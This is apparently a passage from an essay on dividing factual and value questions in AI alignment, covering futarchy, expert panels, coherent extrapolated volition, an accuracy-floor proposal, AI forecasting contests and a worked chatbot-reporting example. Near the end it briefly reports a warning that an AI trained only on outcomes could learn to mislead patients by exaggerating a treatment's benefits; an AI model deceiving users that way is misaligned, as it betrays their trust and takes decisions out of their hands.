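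The market produces two estimates of national welfare for each policy, one if it passes and one if it fails. Each estimate is the price of bets that pay out according to national welfare, and the market refunds the bets on whichever outcome does not happen. The difference between the two prices shows how much better or worse traders expect things to be with the policy. Hanson trusts these prices because people who know little tend to lose money or stay away. He notes that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts.

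Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines values and information, and that he wants to replace only the information part. Under his plan, the legislature draws the line between the two when it defines welfare. In his longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the definition can include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. Someone who opposes medical advice from software, however accurate, could therefore ask for the definition to count such advice as bad. Under the paper's proposal, courts can also strike down some changes to the definition.

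Critics doubt that a country could agree on one measure. Hanson answers in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that anyone who wants to act consistently has to reduce their values to a single scale. But Mongin pointed out that what is true of rational individuals isn't necessarily true of groups.

Recent trials of futarchy come from cryptocurrency organisations. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, an expert council and a group of forecasters using play money each chose five of 22 projects to receive grants in 2025. The grants were meant to attract deposits to a group of linked networks. The council and the forecasters agreed on two projects. After 84 days, the forecasters' choices had attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters had predicted that their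 five projects would gain $239 million, which was roughly $200 million too high.

Each side chose only three projects that the other did not, so the trial cannot show which method is better. Council members also complained that they had little more than a list of names to go on, although Optimism replied that they had been free to run their usual process. Even counting deposits caused confusion. Both groups put the same project in their top two, although it gained nothing by the official definition.

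A later trial at Uniswap, another cryptocurrency organisation, used real money. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports $70,000 of trading and a $207 million rise in the winning project's deposits. But the update does not compare the winner with the losing projects, and the foundation was also paying for other campaigns to attract deposits at the time. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have joined a platform for such markets. Some of these markets measure welfare by the price of a project's own token, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that people can manipulate them unless human reviewers screen the proposals. Those reviewers would then control the agenda.

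Conditional prices can mislead even when every trader is honest. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares them to statistics on vitamin D. People with high levels have lower death rates, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner. Someone betting on a stranger's survival should therefore consider the stranger's vitamin D level even if vitamin D has no effect on survival.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a wasteful proposal to build a giant bronze bull to celebrate prosperity. Suppose that a strong and a weak economy are equally likely, that national welfare without the bull will be 100 in a strong economy and 60 in a weak one, and that the bull would reduce welfare by 2 in both. Traders expect the market to approve the bull 90% of the time in a strong economy and 10% of the time in a weak one. Expected welfare is then 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 58 = 94 if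 the market approves the bull, and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 if it does not. The market therefore approves the bull, even though building it reduces welfare, because approval is evidence that the economy is strong.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that these markets estimate what will happen given a decision, which can differ from what the decision would cause. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* suggests letting insiders trade, announcing decision times in advance, or making some decisions at random. A few random decisions would not help much, since replacing the market's choice with a coin toss 5% of the time would shrink the gap in the example only from 30 points to about 28. The size of the bias in practice is unclear, because the main evidence from a real organisation is an internal market at Ford whose overoptimism could have other explanations.

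A developer can avoid most of this problem by asking traders about a fact that her decision does not affect. If she will audit 1,000 of the chatbot's medical answers whatever she decides, traders can bet on the result. She can then combine their forecast with people's values herself.

### Experts for the facts, the public for the values

Governments already divide some decisions between experts and the public. Britain's government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion heard from doctors and lawyers before its members voted. In the 1990s the philosopher Thomas Christiano defended a similar division for democracy as a whole, in which citizens choose society's aims and leave the means largely to experts and officials. If the medical question were divided this way, pharmacologists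 would estimate how often the AI's answers are safe, and patients would say how safe they need to be.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner objected that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If a pharmacologist thinks the AI's answer is 60% likely to be safe but reports only that it is "safe", she has sided with Ana, who requires 50%, against Carla, who requires 75%.

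The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Developers should likewise ask experts for probabilities instead of verdicts. But values can also affect the evidence behind a probability. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed experiments in which pathologists examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Some slides were ambiguous. If pathologists count every doubtful growth as a tumour, regulators are less likely to miss a cancer risk but more likely to impose needless costs on industry.

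Douglas accepts that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but not that they can replace evidence. A scientist may demand more evidence about a dangerous drug, but she may not conclude that the drug is safe because she wants it to be. A developer can follow this principle by asking experts for an estimate under each reasonable way of counting doubtful cases. If every estimate leads to the same decision, the choice of standard makes no difference. If not, that choice is partly a question of values, and the public should help make it.

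### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" gives the example of someone who wants a diamond and has to choose one of two boxes. She chooses box A because she guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense, she wants box B. If an AI knows where the diamond is and gives her box B, it has taken the facts from its own knowledge and the goal from her.

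Ben is in her position if he refuses medical answers only because he underestimates them. To learn what he would want if he knew more, the AI only has to replace his 0.2 with a better estimate. The rest of Yudkowsky's definition goes much further, because thinking faster and growing up further together could change people's values as well as their beliefs. Perhaps Carla would fear an unsafe answer less after years of reflection, or perhaps she would fear it more. Nobody can meet the improved Carla to find out. If an AI said that she would accept the risk on reflection, her present objections would not prove it wrong. (Yudkowsky later wrote that people should not attempt this with the first advanced AI they build.)

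Ideal reasoners might also keep disagreeing. Joel Leibo and colleagues argued this in a 2025 essay that compares society to a patchy, polychrome quilt. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would reach the same beliefs and values. In their view, people live together through conventions, norms and institutions that manage disagreement without ending it.

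Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal reply that people do not need to agree about everything, because the AI would act only on the wishes they share. Leibo and colleagues answer that someone still has to judge which wishes those are, and will do so from inside one culture. This is a strong objection to letting an AI decide what everyone would want, but a weaker one to combining the values people say they hold now, which works even if nobody ever changes their mind. The objection also applies less to facts. Different cultures can use the same answer about whether two medicines interact, even though they may always weigh risks differently.

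### Accuracy as a floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would give people's preferences much less influence over what an AI treats as fact. They propose training AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Developers would adapt an AI to its users' values only in ways that meet these requirements. For example, it could give career advice suited to a culture that relies on family support in old age, but it could not tell users that a false claim was true because most people in their country believed it.

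Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accurate AI but often reward answers that agree with them. They think asking raters to suppose different facts would be only a partial improvement, because the standard of accuracy would still depend on what people prefer. They would judge accuracy by calibration and forecasting scores instead.

An AI is *calibrated* if the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make it useful. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's medical answers are safe. A model that gives every answer a 0.6 chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Forecasting scores such as the Brier score can penalise this. The Brier score averages the same squared errors as the quadratic rule for paying raters, so lower is better. The first model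 scores 0.24. A second model gives half the answers 0.9 and half 0.3, and is calibrated in both groups. It scores 0.15 because its probabilities help distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

Kazeev and Phan place a question in the floor if it has an external benchmark. Factual questions have one, and so does the question of whether a plan will succeed once the user has chosen a goal. Where no benchmark favours one side, and neither side would require an AI to break the floor's other rules, they want the AI to adapt to its users. In practice, the people who build benchmarks, audits and safety tests would decide much of what belongs in the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that others can challenge it.

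Kazeev and Phan's floor excludes less than they suggest. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. That belief is partly a claim about what happens to children, so evidence of harm can count against it. But they also want the floor to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation, which a person can support without any factual error. The rule of law does not exclude caste segregation either, because they define it as predictable and impartial enforcement, and a state can enforce an unjust rule in that way. Accuracy can undermine the false beliefs that support a prejudice, but a developer needs a moral principle to reject the prejudice itself, and she should state that principle openly.

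| Proposal | Source of facts | Source of values | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futarchy | Betting markets | Elected representatives | The legislature, under the courts |
| Experts and public | Specialists | Citizens | Whoever organises the process |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI's knowledge | People's wishes after ideal reflection | The AI, following its designers' definition |
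| Accuracy floor | Evidence, checked by forecasting scores | Users, within the floor | Developers and the authors of benchmarks |

### Should an AI use its own beliefs?

An AI that knows more pharmacology than its users would serve them badly by acting on their average estimate. Contests between human and AI forecasters give some idea of how far to trust an AI's estimates. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus from May to August 2026. The two groups were in a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question (*p* = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were all human. The bots' result also depended on selecting the best ones, since a team of all 274 scored about 12 points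 below the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters' results date from July 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. On some questions the AI models could also see market prices, and one model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The copier line* reports that none of the 527 forecasters on the test demonstrably beat the prices they were shown.

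Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the large human lead on Metaculus that it mentions has since disappeared. But its point about copying matters to developers, because an AI may look like an excellent forecaster by repeating a market's forecasts, and most disputed questions about AI policy have no market to copy.

The contest also used questions that public records settle within months. *FutureEval spring results* gives two typical examples: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in one quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier is harder to settle. The question has no resolution date, nobody can observe how the same teenagers would have felt without the chatbot, and researchers may disagree about how to measure loneliness. A good record on the first kind of question is therefore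 only weak evidence of skill at the second. Among human forecasters, as the dispute about AI risk showed, short-run accuracy did not favour either side's view of the long run.

A developer can narrow the gap by turning part of a disputed question into one that somebody will settle. She could ask several AI systems to predict the result of a randomised trial in which some teenagers stop using the chatbot for three months. If they predict a series of such trials well, she has a reason to trust them on the next one. Seeing why forecasters disagree also helps. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI systems side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons.

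An AI's estimates deserve special caution when they concern the AI itself. In the medical question, the disputed fact is how reliable the AI's answers are, and its developer profits if people think they are reliable. A single model may also advise millions of people, so a mistake in its beliefs affects all of them at once.

The AI's estimate should therefore usually be one forecast among several, weighted by the AI's record on similar questions. The AI can act on the combined figure and still tell users that its own estimate is different. Under the accuracy floor, it could not present the group's figure as its own view, because Kazeev and Phan define honesty partly as not asserting claims that are probably false by the model's own estimates.

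### One rule, step by step

Suppose schools are arguing over whether a tutoring chatbot should tell teachers when it suspects a student of cheating. The organiser first splits the question into a factual part, how many of these reports would be right, and a value part, how many would have to be right for the reports to be worth making. The organiser also asks whether people would want the reports if every one of them were right, to identify anyone who objects to the monitoring itself.

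She then puts the questions to 100 students, parents and teachers. She asks for their estimates first, because thinking about a moral question can change people's factual answers. They fall into four groups:

| People | Share of reports they expect to be right | Share they require | Do they want reports? | Would they at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 80% | yes | yes |
| 30 | 95% | 90% | yes | no |
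| 15 | 60% | 70% | no | yes |
| 25 | 60% | no share is enough | no | no |

Next she combines the estimates. Their average is 81%, but she can get a better estimate by running a trial. The chatbot writes 1,000 reports that no teacher sees, and independent investigators find that 850 were right, so the true share of correct reports is probably between 83% and 87%. She uses this single estimate for everyone, whereas the robot with two owners judged each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs.

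To combine the values, she counts how many people would accept reports that are right 85% of the time. Only 45 would, so the chatbot should not send them. She does not have to compare one person's utilities with another's, but she ignores how strongly each person feels. Using the average of the original estimates would have led to the same decision, since the chatbot should send reports only if at least 90% of them are right.

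Finally, she compares this result with what people said they wanted. Sixty of the 100 asked for the reports, so the procedure overrides what a majority asked for, which many people would call paternalistic.

Misleading people for their own good would be paternalistic. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI trained only on outcomes would learn to do this, for instance by exaggerating the benefits of a treatment so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, even when a lie would do good. The organiser can respect the same limit by showing everyone the result of the trial and asking again. If the 30 people who require 90% now oppose the reports, she has followed their own standard. If a decision affected only the person asking, the AI could give its estimate and then do as that person wished, but a decision to report students also affects people who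 did not ask for it.

Some of the 30 may still want the reports. Suppose 20 of them say that the threat of a report would stop students from cheating. The organiser never asked about this factual belief, so her split was incomplete. She should go back to the first step, add a question about deterrence and test it. Comparing the result with people's direct preferences can reveal such gaps, and a large difference is a reason to delay the decision. If people reject the trial because they distrust the investigators, the organiser could let them help choose new ones.

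The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that futarchy would work because he did not think anyone could separate values and beliefs so easily. The definition of "cheating" shows the difficulty. Suppose that 100 of the 850 correct reports were about students who had let a chatbot fix their grammar, and that 60 of the reports marked as wrong were about students who had asked one for an outline. If neither counts as cheating, 75% of the reports were right, and 15 people would accept them. If both count, 91% were right, and 75 people would accept them. An official who settled the definition as a technical detail would decide the result.

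This is a serious objection to letting experts, developers or an AI draw the line alone. But having people vote on the rule as a whole does not remove that power, because each voter then applies a private definition of cheating. A separated procedure at least makes the definition visible. The organiser can publish how she classified each question, let participants challenge the classification, and report the result under each definition. Where the definition changes the result, she should ask the participants which one to use.

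A procedure can also get the facts right and still be unfair. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task in choosing values for AI is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles. On this view, an accurate estimate does not give a majority the right to impose its values on everyone else.

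Gabriel's point is about moral principles, so one can accept it and still demand accurate facts. A fair procedure needs those facts to show who is harmed by mistakes. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 reports were about students writing in their second language, and that only 120 of these (60%) were right, compared with 91% of the reports about other students. Of the 100 participants, 75 would accept the reports about other students, but none would accept reports that were right only 60% of the time. The schools could report nobody, report everybody, or exempt students who write in a second language. They cannot determine which of these is fair by making the forecasts more accurate, so they would have to ask the students, including those whom the chatbot most often wrongly accuses.
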